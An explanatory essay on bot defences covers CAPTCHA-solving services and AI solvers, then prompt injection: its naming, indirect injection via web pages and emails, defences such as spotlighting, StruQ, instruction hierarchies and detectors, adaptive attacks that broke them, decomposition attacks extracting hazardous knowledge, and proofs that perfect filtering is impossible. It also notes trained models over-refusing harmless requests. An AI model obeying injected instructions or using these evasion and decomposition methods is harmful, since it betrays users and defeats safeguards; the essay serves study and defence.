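Years earlier, criminals had found it simpler to pay people to solve CAPTCHAs. For *Re: CAPTCHAs* (2010), Motoyama, Levchenko and colleagues bought answers from eight solving services and signed up as workers at two of them. A customer's software sends the puzzle image to the service, a worker types the answer, and the software enters it on the website. The median answer took 14 seconds, and 86 to 89% of answers were correct at seven of the eight services.

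Competition had pushed prices very low. In 2007 workers could earn as much as $10 per thousand puzzles, but by 2010 the usual wage was about $0.75 and some earned $0.50. Customers paid between $1 and $20 per thousand. To find out where the workers lived, Motoyama and colleagues sent them images with the text "Enter the current time" in 14 languages. Most workers typed the sentence back, but 78% of the 1,583 who gave a recognisable time were in the time zone that includes China.

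A CAPTCHA is supposed to admit humans, so no puzzle design can keep these workers out. In December 2009 Microsoft began using a puzzle that asked users to pick out the cats from photographs of cats and dogs. Five weeks later one service was selling answers to it for $4 per thousand, twice its normal price, even though workers took 39 seconds per puzzle and got only 46.5% right.

Software solvers were still a niche product at the time because a website could change its puzzle in a day, and the attacker then needed a new program. When a programmer published a solver for reCAPTCHA in December 2009, Google changed the puzzle within six weeks. Motoyama and colleagues point out that in antivirus and spam filtering the attacker produces new items and the defender has to recognise them, which is usually the harder job, whereas CAPTCHAs reverse these roles. The owner of one solving service had tried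 software and called it "a big waste of time". A program that cost $10,000 to write and solved 30% of puzzles would have to produce 20 million correct answers, in more than 65 million attempts, to break even against workers paid $0.50 per thousand.

CAPTCHAs stopped some abuse even when solving one cost only a tenth of a cent. Kanich and colleagues' study of the Storm botnet implied that a pharmacy spam message earned roughly a thousandth of a cent, so a spammer who opened a new email account had to send about 100 messages from it to recover the cost of the CAPTCHA. This figure is rough, partly because Storm didn't send its spam from webmail accounts, but it shows that a provider could make spamming unprofitable by watching new accounts and closing the bad ones before they had sent 100 messages. Google was already asking some new users to confirm a phone number, but it spared most people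 this more annoying check by requiring it only after a user had passed a CAPTCHA and done something suspicious, such as opening several accounts from one address.

Krebs on Security (2012) judged CAPTCHAs ineffective as long as people would solve them for pennies a day. That is fair for businesses that profit well from each account, and at one solving service with thousands of customers, five to ten of them generated 75% of the traffic. But a spam comment on an obscure blog may earn less than a tenth of a cent, so a CAPTCHA alone can be enough to deter it.

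### Picture grids, 2014 to 2026

In 2014 Google introduced the second version of reCAPTCHA, which begins with a box labelled "I'm not a robot". If the user appears to be human, ticking the box is enough. Otherwise the user sees a grid of pictures and must select every square containing an object such as a bus or a fire hydrant. Some grids show separate photographs, and others divide a single photograph, which is harder because an object may barely extend into a square.

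Programs could solve about 70% of these grids by 2016. Early versions accepted answers with one or two wrong squares, but Google evidently made the marking stricter. *An Object Detection based Solver for Google's Image reCAPTCHA v2* (2021) found that on one kind of grid, an answer with a single wrong square passed at most 6% of the time. The paper's solver still completed about 85% of the grids that asked it to select pictures, in 17.5 seconds on average.

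Plesner, Vontobel and Wattenhofer (2024) reported a 100% pass rate in *Breaking reCAPTCHAv2*. This figure counts a pass however many grids the bot needed, while the earlier 70% was a rate per grid, so the improvement is smaller than it looks. But Google's system gives people several grids as well. When the bot used a real person's browsing history, it needed 2.7 grids per pass on average, and a human tester under the same conditions needed 3.5. With only one tester, the difference could easily be chance, but the number of grids didn't distinguish the bot from the tester.

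All of these programs needed training on labelled pictures, a fixed list of objects or a paid service. Sivakorn and Gottlieb (2026), in *Robot Visions*, used two free image models that had no training on CAPTCHAs and ran on an ordinary laptop. The models got only 58% of the separate-photograph grids and 43.5% of the single-photograph grids exactly right, but the bot passed 463 of 500 live reCAPTCHA sessions (92.6%), with a median time of 57 seconds. Sivakorn and Gottlieb attribute the difference to lenient marking. Repeated attempts probably explain much of it, since the bot could try up to 20 grids in a session and used 2,931 in total, about six for every pass. Some of the sessions were also on demonstration pages, which protect nothing.

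In another test, Sivakorn and Gottlieb gave Claude Code, a commercial AI assistant, a page of plain-English instructions. Working from saved images, it solved 95.5% of the grids made of separate photographs and 50.5% of the others. It was often too slow on live pages, where a session expires after about two minutes. The easier grids cost 15 cents each and the harder ones 27 cents, at least 150 times what the cheapest human services charged per puzzle in 2010.

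The free models don't save an attacker much money either. Counting failed sessions, the laptop passed about once every 104 seconds, or some 830 times a day. Human solvers at 2010 prices would have done the same number for a few dollars at most. But the attacker no longer depends on a supply of workers, and someone who can't program can now build a bot.

### People against programs

In *An Empirical Study & Evaluation of Modern CAPTCHAs*, Searles, Nakatsuka and colleagues (2023) had 1,400 paid participants solve 14,000 CAPTCHAs of the kinds used on popular websites, and compared their results with the best published figures for bots.

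| Puzzle | People: seconds | People: accuracy | Bots: seconds | Bots: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| reCAPTCHA tick box | 3.1–4.9 | 71–85% | 1.4 | 100% |
| Distorted text | 9–15.3 | 50–84% | under 1 | 99.8% |
| reCAPTCHA picture grid | 15–26 | 81% | 17.5 | 85% |
| hCaptcha, a rival picture puzzle | 18–32 | 71–81% | 14.9 | 98% |
| Geetest, a sliding jigsaw piece | 28–30 | not available | 5.3 | 96% |

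Searles and colleagues ran no bots themselves, and the bot figures come from separate papers that tested different versions of the puzzles. The accuracy figure for distorted text is the rate at which participants agreed with one another, and it rises to between 73 and 93% if capitalisation is ignored. On reCAPTCHA's picture grids, people and bots did about equally well. Even with generous allowances for these problems, none of the puzzles came close to Chellapilla and Simard's target success rates of 80% for people and 0.01% for bots.

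Making the puzzles harder would not have restored the gap. When Searles and colleagues switched hCaptcha from easy to difficult, people's accuracy fell from 81% to 71%. Older participants were also slower, by about 0.09 seconds for each year of age. In a follow-up study, 174 of the 574 people who started gave up before the end, even though they were being paid. They faced ten CAPTCHAs in a row, which no real website would ask for, so a typical site surely loses a smaller share of its visitors. But nearly half of those who left while creating what they thought were ordinary accounts did so before solving a single CAPTCHA.

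Plesner and colleagues write that a good CAPTCHA marks the boundary between "the most intelligent machine and the least intelligent human". Designers had to keep every puzzle solvable for people with poor eyesight, little experience of computers or a different native language, and the best programs surpassed that level on one task after another. Google tried for a while to make its text puzzles easier. *Easy Does It*, by Bursztein, Moscicki and colleagues, describes two new versions designed for usability, starting with a test on more than 27,000 people. This made the puzzles less annoying but did nothing to stop the programs. Better AI helped only the attacker, because the defender could not retrain the public the way it can retrain a spam filter. In the contest over prompts, both attackers and defenders can use better AI.

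### From puzzles to reputation

Google responded by relying less on the puzzle and more on what it knew about the visitor. The third version of reCAPTCHA shows no puzzle at all. It scores a visitor's behaviour from 0.0 (likely a bot) to 1.0 (likely a human), and the website's operator decides what score to accept. Like sender reputation in email, this approach makes the attacker imitate a history of behaviour as well as give a correct answer.

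Plesner and colleagues found that without cookies or browsing history, their bot had to solve 8.4 grids per pass on average, about three times as many as with them. The system also tracked internet addresses. When the bot made every attempt from one address, it passed about 20 times and then failed to get through after nearly 200 grids. An attacker can respond by using real people's browsing histories and spreading attempts over many addresses. This takes more work than solving a grid, but botnet operators are familiar with it.

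The score works against honest visitors who have no history, such as people who delete their cookies or use a new computer. A website that turned them away would lose customers and might cut people off from services they need, so it usually gives them the picture grid instead. Every session in Sivakorn and Gottlieb's test used a fresh browser with no history and no Google account, and the bot passed 92.6% of them. The grid therefore lets in unknown bots as well as unknown people, and Sivakorn and Gottlieb call it the weakest link in the defence.

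People whom the system does recognise give up some privacy. *Dazed & Confused* (2023), a study of the second version of reCAPTCHA, argues that the system's real purpose is to collect free picture labels and tracking data while "masquerading as a security service". It notes that Google adopted picture puzzles four years after researchers had broken similar ones. That is a good reason to doubt the puzzle's security, but it doesn't establish Google's motive, and the system did stop Plesner and colleagues' bot when the bot kept using one address. Whatever the motive, the objection to tracking holds because the score requires data about what people do online.

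Device attestation could provide evidence without a browsing history. The maker of a phone or computer puts a secret key in a protected chip, and the chip signs a statement that the device is genuine and its software unaltered. If a website limits how many accounts each device can open, an attacker who wants a thousand accounts needs many real devices, which cost far more than a thousand solved puzzles. The signature doesn't prove that a person is holding the device, so a rack of real phones would pass. Attestation could also shut out people with old hardware or unusual software, and it gives device makers a say in who may use a website. A permanent device number would let websites track people, but a design with single-use anonymous tokens would avoid this.

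AI agents raise a more basic difficulty, because telling people from programs no longer shows which visitors a website should admit. A railway may want to serve an agent that books a ticket for its owner, but keep out a human worker who solves puzzles for a spammer. With a signed agent identity, the company that runs an agent attaches a cryptographic signature to each request, much as a mail server signs a message under DKIM. The website can then check which company is responsible, record how its agents behave and block them if they cause trouble. Signing helps websites admit good agents more than it helps them catch bad ones, because a signature doesn't reveal an agent's intentions and a malicious bot can leave it out and pose as a person.

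Puzzles have been abandoned, or nearly so, as a way to tell people from programs. Distorted text stopped being the main barrier once programs could read it better than people, and Google now shows picture grids mainly to visitors it can't identify by other means. Websites have been slower to remove the puzzles. Sivakorn and Gottlieb cite a survey in which more than a quarter of the million most popular sites used CAPTCHAs, and 94% of those used visual ones. The puzzles still slow down carelessly written bots and add a small cost to each account.

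The evidence that websites have contained bots is weaker than the evidence that filters have contained spam. Free email and open comment pages survived, which suggests that puzzles, scores, phone checks and account closures together kept abuse tolerable. But nobody has published the equivalent of a spam filter's miss rate for fake accounts, and how well these defences work varies from site to site. Even a broken CAPTCHA may be enough protection when an account is worth less than a tenth of a cent to an attacker. If an account is worth several dollars, the puzzle mostly wastes honest visitors' time, and the website has to rely on what it learns about the account after letting it in.

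## Instructions and training against prompt injection, 2022 to 2025

Between 2022 and 2025, developers tried to stop prompt injection by warning models about it, marking untrusted text, training models to ignore instructions in that text, and adding detectors. Most of these defences did well in their inventors' own tests. But when researchers designed attacks for each defence, they broke nearly all of them, often within a few dozen attempts.

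### The naming of prompt injection

In September 2022 Riley Goodside asked GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, to translate a sentence into French. The sentence included an instruction to ignore that request and output a joke phrase instead, and the model followed it. Goodside then added a warning that the text might contain directions meant to trick the model, but the attack still worked.

A day after Goodside's post, *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3* (Willison, 2022) named the problem after SQL injection, in which an attacker types database commands into a form meant for a name or password. Programmers stop that attack by sending the command and the data to the database separately, and Willison hoped model makers could offer something similar. OpenAI already had a version of GPT-3 with separate fields for the instruction and the text, but injections in the text field still worked. By April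 2023, Willison thought real separation was extremely difficult, if not impossible, given how language models were designed.

The first public victim was a recruitment company's Twitter bot, which used GPT-3 to reply to posts about remote work. People soon got it to accuse a US senator of being the Zodiac Killer. The next day Willison (2022) wrote in *I don’t know how to solve prompt injection* that the problem worried him more than older security problems because testing could not prove that a defence would stop every possible attack, anyone who could write a sentence could attack, and each new version of a model might respond differently to the same defence.

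Some readers suggested using a second model to detect the attacks. Marco Buono showed the difficulty by writing an injection that also told the detector to report nothing wrong, and the detector did so. Willison responded to these proposals in a third post, "You can't solve AI security problems with more AI". ArnoldIT's *Let Technology Solve the Problem* (2022) quotes the post's main argument, that a defence which works 99% of the time is no good against attackers: "If there is a 1% gap in your protection they will find it."

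A 1% gap matters more when a single successful attack can do more harm. A spam email that gets through does little harm, but a prompt injection may do serious harm if the agent can send money or private files.

### Attacks hidden in web pages and emails

Goodside and the people who teased the Twitter bot typed their attacks directly to the models. Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023) pointed out in *Not what you've signed up for* that an attacker could instead leave the text where somebody else's model would read it, which they called indirect prompt injection.

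Greshake and colleagues' targets included Bing Chat, a Microsoft chatbot that could read the web page a user had open. Instructions on the page could influence the chatbot even when the user couldn't see them. The researchers described similar attacks through emails, shared documents and code that programming assistants read. An email assistant that followed instructions in a malicious message might forward it to other people's assistants, spreading the attack like a computer worm.

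This gave criminals a reason to be interested. Making a chatbot say something silly earns nothing, but an injection on a popular page could steal data from many strangers, and writing one takes little technical skill. Greshake and colleagues showed that such attacks were possible but did not measure how often they would succeed. At the time, they knew of no effective defence.

### Warnings, repetition and marked text

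The simplest defence is a warning that tells the model not to obey anything in the document it is about to read. Hines, Lopez and colleagues (2024), in *Defending Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks With Spotlighting*, tested this at Microsoft on 1,000 documents, each containing an instruction to abandon the task and reply with one keyword. GPT-3.5 Turbo obeyed in about 60% of cases without the warning, and adding it hardly changed the rate. Adding examples of how to respond to an attack brought the rate below 5%, but Hines and colleagues distrusted this result because the examples resembled the attacks in the test.

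Another simple defence, called sandwiching, repeats the user's request after the outside text, so that the last instruction the model reads is the user's. This keeps the model on the user's task but does nothing to stop an injection written to look like part of that task.

Spotlighting, the method that Hines and colleagues proposed, makes outside text look different from everything else the model reads. It has three versions:

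1. Delimiting puts a symbol before and after the outside text. The developer tells the model never to obey anything between the symbols.
2. Datamarking puts a symbol between all the words of the outside text, so the model sees a reminder throughout.
3. Encoding converts the outside text into a standard computer code such as base64, which represents data as letters, digits and a few symbols. The model has to decode the text as it reads.

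Delimiting roughly halved the attack success rate on GPT-3.5 Turbo. Datamarking reduced it to 3.1% when the model summarised documents and 8.0% when it answered questions about them. Encoding reduced these rates to 0.0% and 1.8%. Datamarking did not lower the model's scores on four standard language tests. GPT-3.5 Turbo performed much worse with encoding, though GPT-4 still performed well on most tests.

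Hines and colleagues advised against delimiting, because an attacker who learns the symbol can insert it to make the untrusted text appear to end early. For datamarking, they suggested choosing a new mark at random each time. An attacker has a 1 in N^k chance of guessing a mark of k characters, each drawn from a set of N. With five characters from a set of 20, that is 1 in 3.2 million.

A random mark makes the boundary hard to forge, but the model can still follow a persuasive instruction in text it correctly identifies as external. The test revealed little about this risk because every attack used the same crude instruction to output a keyword, and none was designed to beat spotlighting. The test also counted an attack as successful only if it took over the whole reply. Hines and colleagues acknowledged they did not clearly understand why the method worked.

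They compared the problem to early telephone networks, which sent control tones and voices down the same wire. Engineers chose tones that speech would not produce by accident, but callers could still play them deliberately. *StruQ* (Chen, Piet and colleagues, 2024) describes how a toy whistle from a cereal box played the right tone, 2,600 hertz, and one caller used it to make free calls. Phone companies ended the fraud by moving the control signals to a separate channel. Spotlighting is more like choosing unusual tones, because the instructions and the data still reach the model together.

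### Training models to keep instructions and data apart

StruQ was an attempt to give language models something like that separate channel. Its first part is ordinary software that receives the developer's instruction and the outside data separately and joins them with reserved separators. The software deletes anything in the data that could pass for a separator, so an attacker can't forge one. The second part is a model trained on some examples with an instruction only in the developer's part of the input, and others with an instruction in the data as well. The model learns to follow the developer's instruction and ignore any in the data.

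StruQ reduced the success rate of every handwritten attack tested to below 2%, with little or no loss of quality in ordinary answers. It was less effective against attacks produced by automated search. On the Llama model, the success rate of attacks that another language model wrote and revised fell from 97% to 9%. The success rate of GCG, which uses the target model's internal calculations to choose a string of characters that makes the wanted reply more likely, fell only from 97% to 58%. The software reliably protects the separators, but whether the model treats them as boundaries depends on its training.

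Two months later, Wallace, Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *The Instruction Hierarchy*, described how OpenAI had trained GPT-3.5 Turbo to put developers' instructions above users', and users' above those from outside tools. The model had to follow lower-ranked instructions that fitted the higher-ranked ones and ignore those that didn't. For example, a chatbot that sells cars should switch to Spanish when a customer asks, but should not sell a car for a dollar.

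Wallace and colleagues used language models to write most of the training examples. For instructions the model should follow, they split a request such as "write a 20-line poem in Spanish" into pieces, put the pieces at different ranks, and trained the model to answer as if it had received the whole request. They trained it to answer as if it had never seen the instructions it should ignore. To write the injections for web pages, they used a separate model that they rewarded for fooling the original one.

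The training improved resistance by up to 63% on the main tests. It also improved resistance to jailbreaks, which were not in the training data, and worked far better than describing the ranks in an instruction, but the model more often refused harmless requests that looked like attacks. Wallace and colleagues also trained it to ignore every instruction it found while browsing, which would be a problem for a user who wants an agent to follow a manual. They wrote that their models were "likely still vulnerable to powerful adversarial attacks".

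OpenAI used the hierarchy in GPT-4o mini, and model makers now commonly train their models to follow similar ones. This training gives attackers a new target, because a model that gives more weight to privileged text will also give more weight to text falsely labelled as privileged. *When Context Gets Root* (2026) describes attacks that exploit this by making a tool's output look as if it came from someone with more authority.

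SecAlign, from some of the developers of StruQ, changed what the model learns from each example. Suppose a user asks for a translation of a letter, and the letter contains a line asking for a poem. StruQ's training minimises

−log p(translation | input)

which makes the translation more likely but ignores the probability of the poem. If the model starts out giving the translation a 10% chance and the poem 30%, training could raise the translation to 40% at the expense of other replies and leave the poem at 30%. (These numbers are invented.) SecAlign shows the model both replies and trains it to widen the gap between them:

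log p(translation | input) − log p(poem | input)

The full method also compares this gap with the one in the original model.

In *SecAlign*, Chen, Chaudhuri and colleagues (2024) reported that no handwritten attack succeeded and that automated ones mostly succeeded less than 10% of the time. They had trained the models only on simple attacks, so it was encouraging that the defence also worked against much more elaborate ones. They later built a larger model, Meta SecAlign, with 70 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). But *May I have your Attention?* (July 2025) presented attacks that broke defences of this type by using knowledge of a model's internal design.

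### Off-the-shelf detectors

Companies that cannot retrain a model can put a detector in front of it. Most of these detectors are small language models trained to separate harmless text from examples of known attacks. A typical one estimates the probability that a document contains an injection and blocks the document if that probability exceeds 50%. Others prompt a general-purpose model to check whether the text contains an attack. Perplexity filters use a language model to measure how improbable a text is, which helps them find the gibberish that methods such as GCG produce.

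*Adaptive Attacks Break Defenses Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Agents* (Zhan, Fang and colleagues, 2025) reports that a detector of the first kind caught 61% of ordinary injections, while one general-purpose model caught 34% and another caught 72%. The perplexity filter caught none of these injections because they were normal sentences, but it caught 65% of attacks that included gibberish generated by GCG.

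The detector Data Sentinel instead asks a model to repeat a secret key and ignore the document that follows. If the model fails to repeat the key, an instruction in the document has probably overridden the request. The Data Sentinel paper reports that the detector missed almost no attacks, even ones designed to adapt to it. MELON runs the agent twice, once with the user's request and once with a request to summarise what the agent's tools returned. If the agent takes the same action both times, the instruction to do so probably came from the tool output, not the user.

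### Attacks designed for each defence

Zhan and colleagues were among the first to test such defences with attacks tailored to agents. They tested eight defences: three detectors, a warning, delimiters, repeating the request, paraphrasing the outside text, and adversarial training. They ran 100 scenarios from a standard test on agents built on two small models, Vicuna-7B and Llama3-8B. Without any defence, ordinary injections succeeded 56% of the time against the Vicuna agent and 9% against the Llama3 agent. Most defences lowered these rates, and adversarial training cut Vicuna's to 12%.

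Zhan and colleagues then used automated methods to add a string of characters to each injection, choosing the string to overcome the defence being tested. Every defence on both models now failed more than half the time. In most cases the detectors' catch rates fell to nearly zero. The researchers had complete access to the model and the defence, which outsiders don't have with a commercial product. Both models were also weak, even for 2025.

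*The Attacker Moves Second* addressed some of these limitations seven months later. Its 14 authors included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, as well as Schulhoff, whose HackAPrompt ran the human part of the study. They attacked 12 defences, some against jailbreaks and others against prompt injections, and used four kinds of attacker:

- The gradient attacker used the model's internal calculations to find changes that made a harmful reply more likely, as GCG does.
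- The reinforcement-learning attacker was a language model that proposed an attack, saw the result, and tried again for five rounds. Training then made its successful strategies more likely.
- The search attacker kept a collection of promising attacks and asked Gemini 2.5 Pro to write variations on them. A second model scored the results from 1 to 10.
- The human attackers were more than 500 people competing for $20,000 in prizes. They could watch the agent respond before they revised their text.

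The researchers chose attackers to suit each defence rather than running all four against all 12. For ten of the defences, at least one automated attacker succeeded 90% of the time or more. The exceptions were PIGuard, a detector that the search attacker beat 71% of the time, and Data Sentinel, where the attacker got the model to do a different task with over 80% accuracy. People also broke every defence in the contest at least once.

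Training against known attacks gave little protection. The reinforcement-learning attacker beat StruQ in every case, usually by imitating text from the developer. The attack success rate against Meta SecAlign rose from a reported 2% with static attacks to 96% with the search attacker. *The Attacker Moves Second* compares this to earlier work on image recognition, where training on a fixed set of attacks also failed, but training against attacks that kept improving alongside the model worked better. Model makers have since tried training language models against improving attacks.

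Eight of the 12 defences protected agents doing office work and travel planning in AgentDojo, a simulated workplace, and seven of these could be added to an existing model. The table shows how often the search attacker beat them on two models. The last column gives the share of ordinary tasks that Gemini completed with the defence in place.

| Added defence | Gemini 2.5 Pro: static attack | Gemini 2.5 Pro: search attacker | GPT-5 Mini: search attacker | Gemini 2.5 Pro: tasks completed |
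|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 75% | 74% |
| Spotlighting | 28% | 99% | 47% | 75% |
| Repeating the request | 21% | 95% | 69% | 73% |
| Protect AI (detector) | 15% | 90% | 81% | 39% |
| PIGuard (detector) | 0% | 71% | 49% | 39% |
| PromptGuard (detector) | 26% | 94% | 75% | 72% |
| Model Armor (detector) | 28% | 90% | 56% | 59% |
| MELON | 0% | 89% | 71% | 58% |

The well-known jump in attack success against spotlighting and repetition, from as low as 1% to over 95%, makes spotlighting look more protective than these figures show it was. The 1% came from spotlighting on Meta SecAlign, which static attacks beat only 5% of the time without it. On Gemini, spotlighting had barely helped even against static attacks. The version in the study also used delimiters, which Hines and colleagues had told developers not to rely on, so datamarking or encoding might have done somewhat better.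 But many successful attacks, instead of forging a boundary, presented the harmful action as a routine step that the agent had to complete before it could help the user, and marking the text more clearly doesn't show that claim to be false.

Detectors struggled for a similar reason. Many successful injections read like ordinary office notes about procedures, and a detector strict enough to catch them would also block genuine notes. Protect AI and PIGuard already cut the number of tasks Gemini completed by almost half. Few companies would accept that loss in exchange for PIGuard's better resistance.

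The choice of model mattered more than most of the added defences. Attacks succeeded less often against GPT-5 Mini with no added defence than against Gemini with any defence except PIGuard. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, spotlighting lowered the attack success rate against GPT-5 Mini from 75% to 47%. This suggests that it added some robustness, although the paper concludes that defences based on instructions added none. With 80 scenarios, a drop that large is unlikely to be due to chance in which scenarios were chosen, though results varied a lot between runs of the search. The researchers expected a bigger search to beat GPT-5 Mini too.

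### From broken defences to actual losses

The study gave its attackers large budgets because it tested whether each defence could be broken, not how much work that would take. This is the right test of a claim that a defence eliminates attacks, and these defences failed it. It seems a poor test of containment, which depends on how much work an attack takes. Many of the attacks took little work, though. In the scenarios where the search attacker succeeded against Gemini, it typically needed only 13 attempts without a defence, 14 with spotlighting and 46 with PIGuard. Against GPT-5 Mini, the figure was 58 without a defence and 110 with MELON, and in at least a quarter of the scenarios all 800 attempts failed.

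People found successful attacks with fewer attempts than the search did. In the 29 scenarios that both tried, at least one person succeeded in each, while the search succeeded in 69%. This compares many people with a single run of a program, and the best individual who tried all 29 succeeded in 75%. Most submissions failed, and fewer than 1% succeeded against GPT-5 Mini with spotlighting, although many of the contestants were probably beginners.

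The search attacker also saw the agent's replies and the detector's confidence scores, which a criminal who plants text on a web page would not see. But anyone can download PromptGuard and several other detectors and test attacks against them in private, as malware sellers do with antivirus scanners.

Attackers still have to guess which defences a target uses, and Zhan and colleagues' results suggest that a wrong guess makes an attack less likely to succeed. Against a Vicuna agent protected by a perplexity filter, attack strings built for the undefended agent succeeded 24% of the time, compared with 76% for strings built to get past the filter. A company that keeps its combination of defences secret, and changes it, may therefore get some of the protection that Graham expected from giving each email user a different spam filter.

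Neither study tells us much about combining defences. Zhan and colleagues tested no combinations. *The Attacker Moves Second* mostly tested defences singly, but it also added each external defence to Meta SecAlign. The strongest pair, Meta SecAlign with PIGuard, still failed 64% of the time and completed only 38% of ordinary tasks. *Gandalf the Red*, which collected 279,000 attacks from players of an online game, had more hopeful results. It found that layering defences helped, as did adapting them to attackers and limiting applications to a narrow purpose. It also found that protective instructions can make a model less useful even when the model refuses nothing.

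No study of these defences measured how much money or data people lost in real use. When Hines and colleagues wrote in early 2024, they knew only of minor incidents, mostly involving researchers. That January the delivery company DPD switched off its AI customer-service bot after customers got it to swear, which The Economist, in an article quoted by Willison (2025), called "annoying rather than costly". The security company PromptArmor showed that more serious attacks were possible. A message in a public channel could make Slack's AI assistant leak secrets from a private one if a user clicked a link. Microsoft (2025) listed indirect prompt injection among the most common techniques in the AI vulnerabilities reported to it, but a reported flaw may be fixed before any criminal uses it.

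## Proofs that perfect filtering is impossible, 2023 to 2026

When researchers break one defence, the next might still hold. Since 2023 several groups have tried to rule out that possibility with proofs about whole classes of defence. Under their assumptions, no filter can stop every attack. But the assumptions are often far from how real systems work, and the proofs don't show how much harm would get past a good filter in ordinary use.

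### Programs, codes and assembled answers

In *LLM Censorship* (2023), Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues made three arguments against filters that judge a text by its meaning. One concerns texts that contain computer programs. By Rice's theorem (1953), no method can correctly decide for every program whether its behaviour has a given property, unless all programs have it or none do. Some programs behave harmlessly and others don't, so no filter can sort every program correctly. Like Cohen's proof about viruses, this doesn't show how many programs a good filter would get wrong. Glukhov and colleagues acknowledge that the theorem strictly applies only to idealised computers with unlimited memory.

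Their argument about hidden codes avoids that problem because it holds for texts of limited length. It concerns a filter that receives only the model's answer. It assumes that the model can encode its answer in any reversible code the user asks for, and that a coded version of a forbidden text is also forbidden if the user can decode it.

1. Suppose the filter permits some texts and forbids others.
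2. Take a permitted text, such as "The train leaves at noon", and a forbidden one.
3. Some code turns the forbidden text into the sentence about the train.
4. A user who has that code can recover the forbidden text from the sentence. The filter doesn't know which code the user has, so it can't safely permit the sentence.

The same reasoning applies to every permitted text, so the filter must either block everything or allow everything. A filter as capable as the model would do no better, because the answer doesn't contain the information the filter needs.

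This is an extreme standard. A filter fails it by passing on a real train time that someone might be using as a code. A defender who accepts a few errors can let the train time through, because hardly anyone will be using it that way. A filter that also reads the user's messages can check them for instructions to encode the answer. Glukhov and colleagues state that the theorem doesn't cover such filters, or filters that read the model's internal states. They point out that a user could set up a secret key with a capable model, using a standard cryptographic method, even if the filter reads every message. But the filter could block the resulting messages, which would be an odd exchange of large numbers followed by gibberish.

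Their last argument concerns forbidden results that a user assembles from permitted pieces. If a model refuses to write a pupil's essay, the pupil can ask for an outline in one conversation, some facts in another and a rewrite of a clumsy paragraph in a third. A filter that judges each conversation separately has no grounds to block any of these requests. In the most extreme version, the filter permits only two answers, and the user gets the model to spell out a forbidden text in binary, one digit per conversation. A page of 2,000 characters, at eight digits each, would take 16,000 conversations, so even a generous limit on attempts would prevent it, but the same limit would not stop the pupil, who needs only three. However, the pieces are useful only to someone who knows what to ask for and how to fit the answers together.

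In *Breach By A Thousand Leaks*, Glukhov, Han and colleagues (2024) tested this kind of assembly on multiple-choice questions about hazardous knowledge. A small attacking model broke each question into innocent-looking ones, sent them to a larger model with filters on its input and output, and combined the answers. On the biology questions, this method extracted about twice as much information as a standard automated jailbreak and triggered the filters less often. On chemistry, the advantage was clear for only one of the two attacking models.

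The same paper replaces the question of whether a filter is perfect with a limit on how much an attacker can expect to learn from k questions. One way to enforce the limit is to answer at random. If the most revealing question would leak 1 unit of forbidden information and the limit is 0.1 units per question, the system answers everyone, including honest users, one time in ten and otherwise returns nothing. If leaks add up across questions, keeping the total from 100 questions to 1 unit means answering one time in a hundred. This is a mathematical version of containment, and a company that applied it to everything would make its system much less useful. The loss is easier to accept if the company applies the limit only to subjects where dangerous and ordinary questions overlap.

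### Behaviours that training makes rare

In *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023) studied what happens when training makes bad behaviour rare but doesn't remove it. They treat a model as a mixture of a well-behaved component and a badly behaved one, which starts with a small weight, α. Any sentence in the prompt that the bad component is more likely to produce than the good one counts as evidence for the bad component and raises its weight. A naive Bayes spam filter adds up the evidence from words in the same way.

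Suppose α is one in a million, and each sentence of the prompt is ten times as likely to come from the bad writer as from the good one. After six sentences the odds are even, and after nine they are 1,000 to 1 in favour of the bad writer. In general, Wolf and colleagues prove that a prompt exists that makes the model behave almost as badly as the bad writer, with a length in sentences of

(1/β) × (log(1/α) + log(1/ε) + log 4)

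Here β measures how much evidence each sentence provides on average (log 10 in the example), and ε is how close the model's behaviour must come to the bad writer's. Since α appears inside a logarithm, making the behaviour a thousand times rarer adds only three sentences to the prompt in the example. If the model writes 1,000 answers and the user sees only the best-behaved one, the prompt needs another three sentences.

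Once an attacker has such a prompt, nearly every answer is bad, so tolerating a few errors doesn't help the defender. Wolf and colleagues suggest that limiting prompt length could help in theory, but their own estimates make this look impractical. For some unwanted behaviours in the Llama models, they estimate that α is between about one in 66 million and one in 10 trillion. Yet about three sentences, written by a copy of the model trained to be disagreeable, were enough to make a Llama 2 chat model disagreeable too. A standing instruction to behave well delayed the change by about one sentence.

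The theorem assumes that the bad writer keeps behaving badly whatever it reads, and remains distinguishable from the good writer however long the text gets. A model that has learned to expect hostile users may not meet these assumptions. If its training included many conversations in which a user wrote something vile and the assistant politely declined, vile text from a user is only weak evidence that the bad writer is at work. β is then small, so the prompt has to be much longer, or may not exist. The theorem also doesn't apply if training removes a behaviour completely, though that would be hard to confirm. It doesn't cover a separate filter that can block the prompt or withhold any of the answers, either. Wolf and colleagues recommend methods that control a model's internal states while it is running.

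### Filters weaker than the model they guard

Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, used cryptography to construct harmful prompts that a filter can't distinguish from harmless ones. Their main theorem assumes that the filter does much less computing than the model. They justify this assumption by arguing that if a company had a trustworthy filter as powerful as the model, it could use the filter's model instead.

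The proof relies on a time-lock puzzle, which takes a long time to solve, even with many computers, unless the solver knows a secret. In this puzzle, the solver squares a number repeatedly, each time keeping only the remainder after dividing by n, the product of two secret prime numbers. For example, starting from 2 and squaring ten times with n = 77 gives 4, 16, 25, 9, 4, 16, 25, 9, 4 and finally 16. Someone who knows that 77 is 7 × 11 can skip most of these steps. They multiply 7 − 1 by 11 − 1 to get 60, find that 2^10 leaves a remainder of 4 when divided by 60, and calculate 2^4 = 16. With very large primes and many squarings, nobody knows a similar shortcut that works without the primes.

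The argument then runs as follows:

1. The attacker makes a puzzle and encrypts a forbidden request, using the puzzle's solution as the key.
2. The attacker uses a language model to write an ordinary-looking prompt. Such a model normally chooses its words partly at random. Here the puzzle and the encrypted request determine those choices, and since both look random, the prompt reads like any other.
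3. The guarded model works out the choices from the prompt, solves the puzzle, decrypts the request and responds to it.
4. The filter doesn't have time to solve the puzzle, and without the solution it can't distinguish the prompt from a harmless one.

The proof shows that any model has a modified version that behaves almost identically on ordinary prompts, but which no filter much faster than the model can protect from disguised harmful prompts. Accepting some errors doesn't help, because a filter that blocked half of the disguised prompts would also block about half of the harmless ones. Limiting the number of attempts doesn't help either, because the attacker needs only one.

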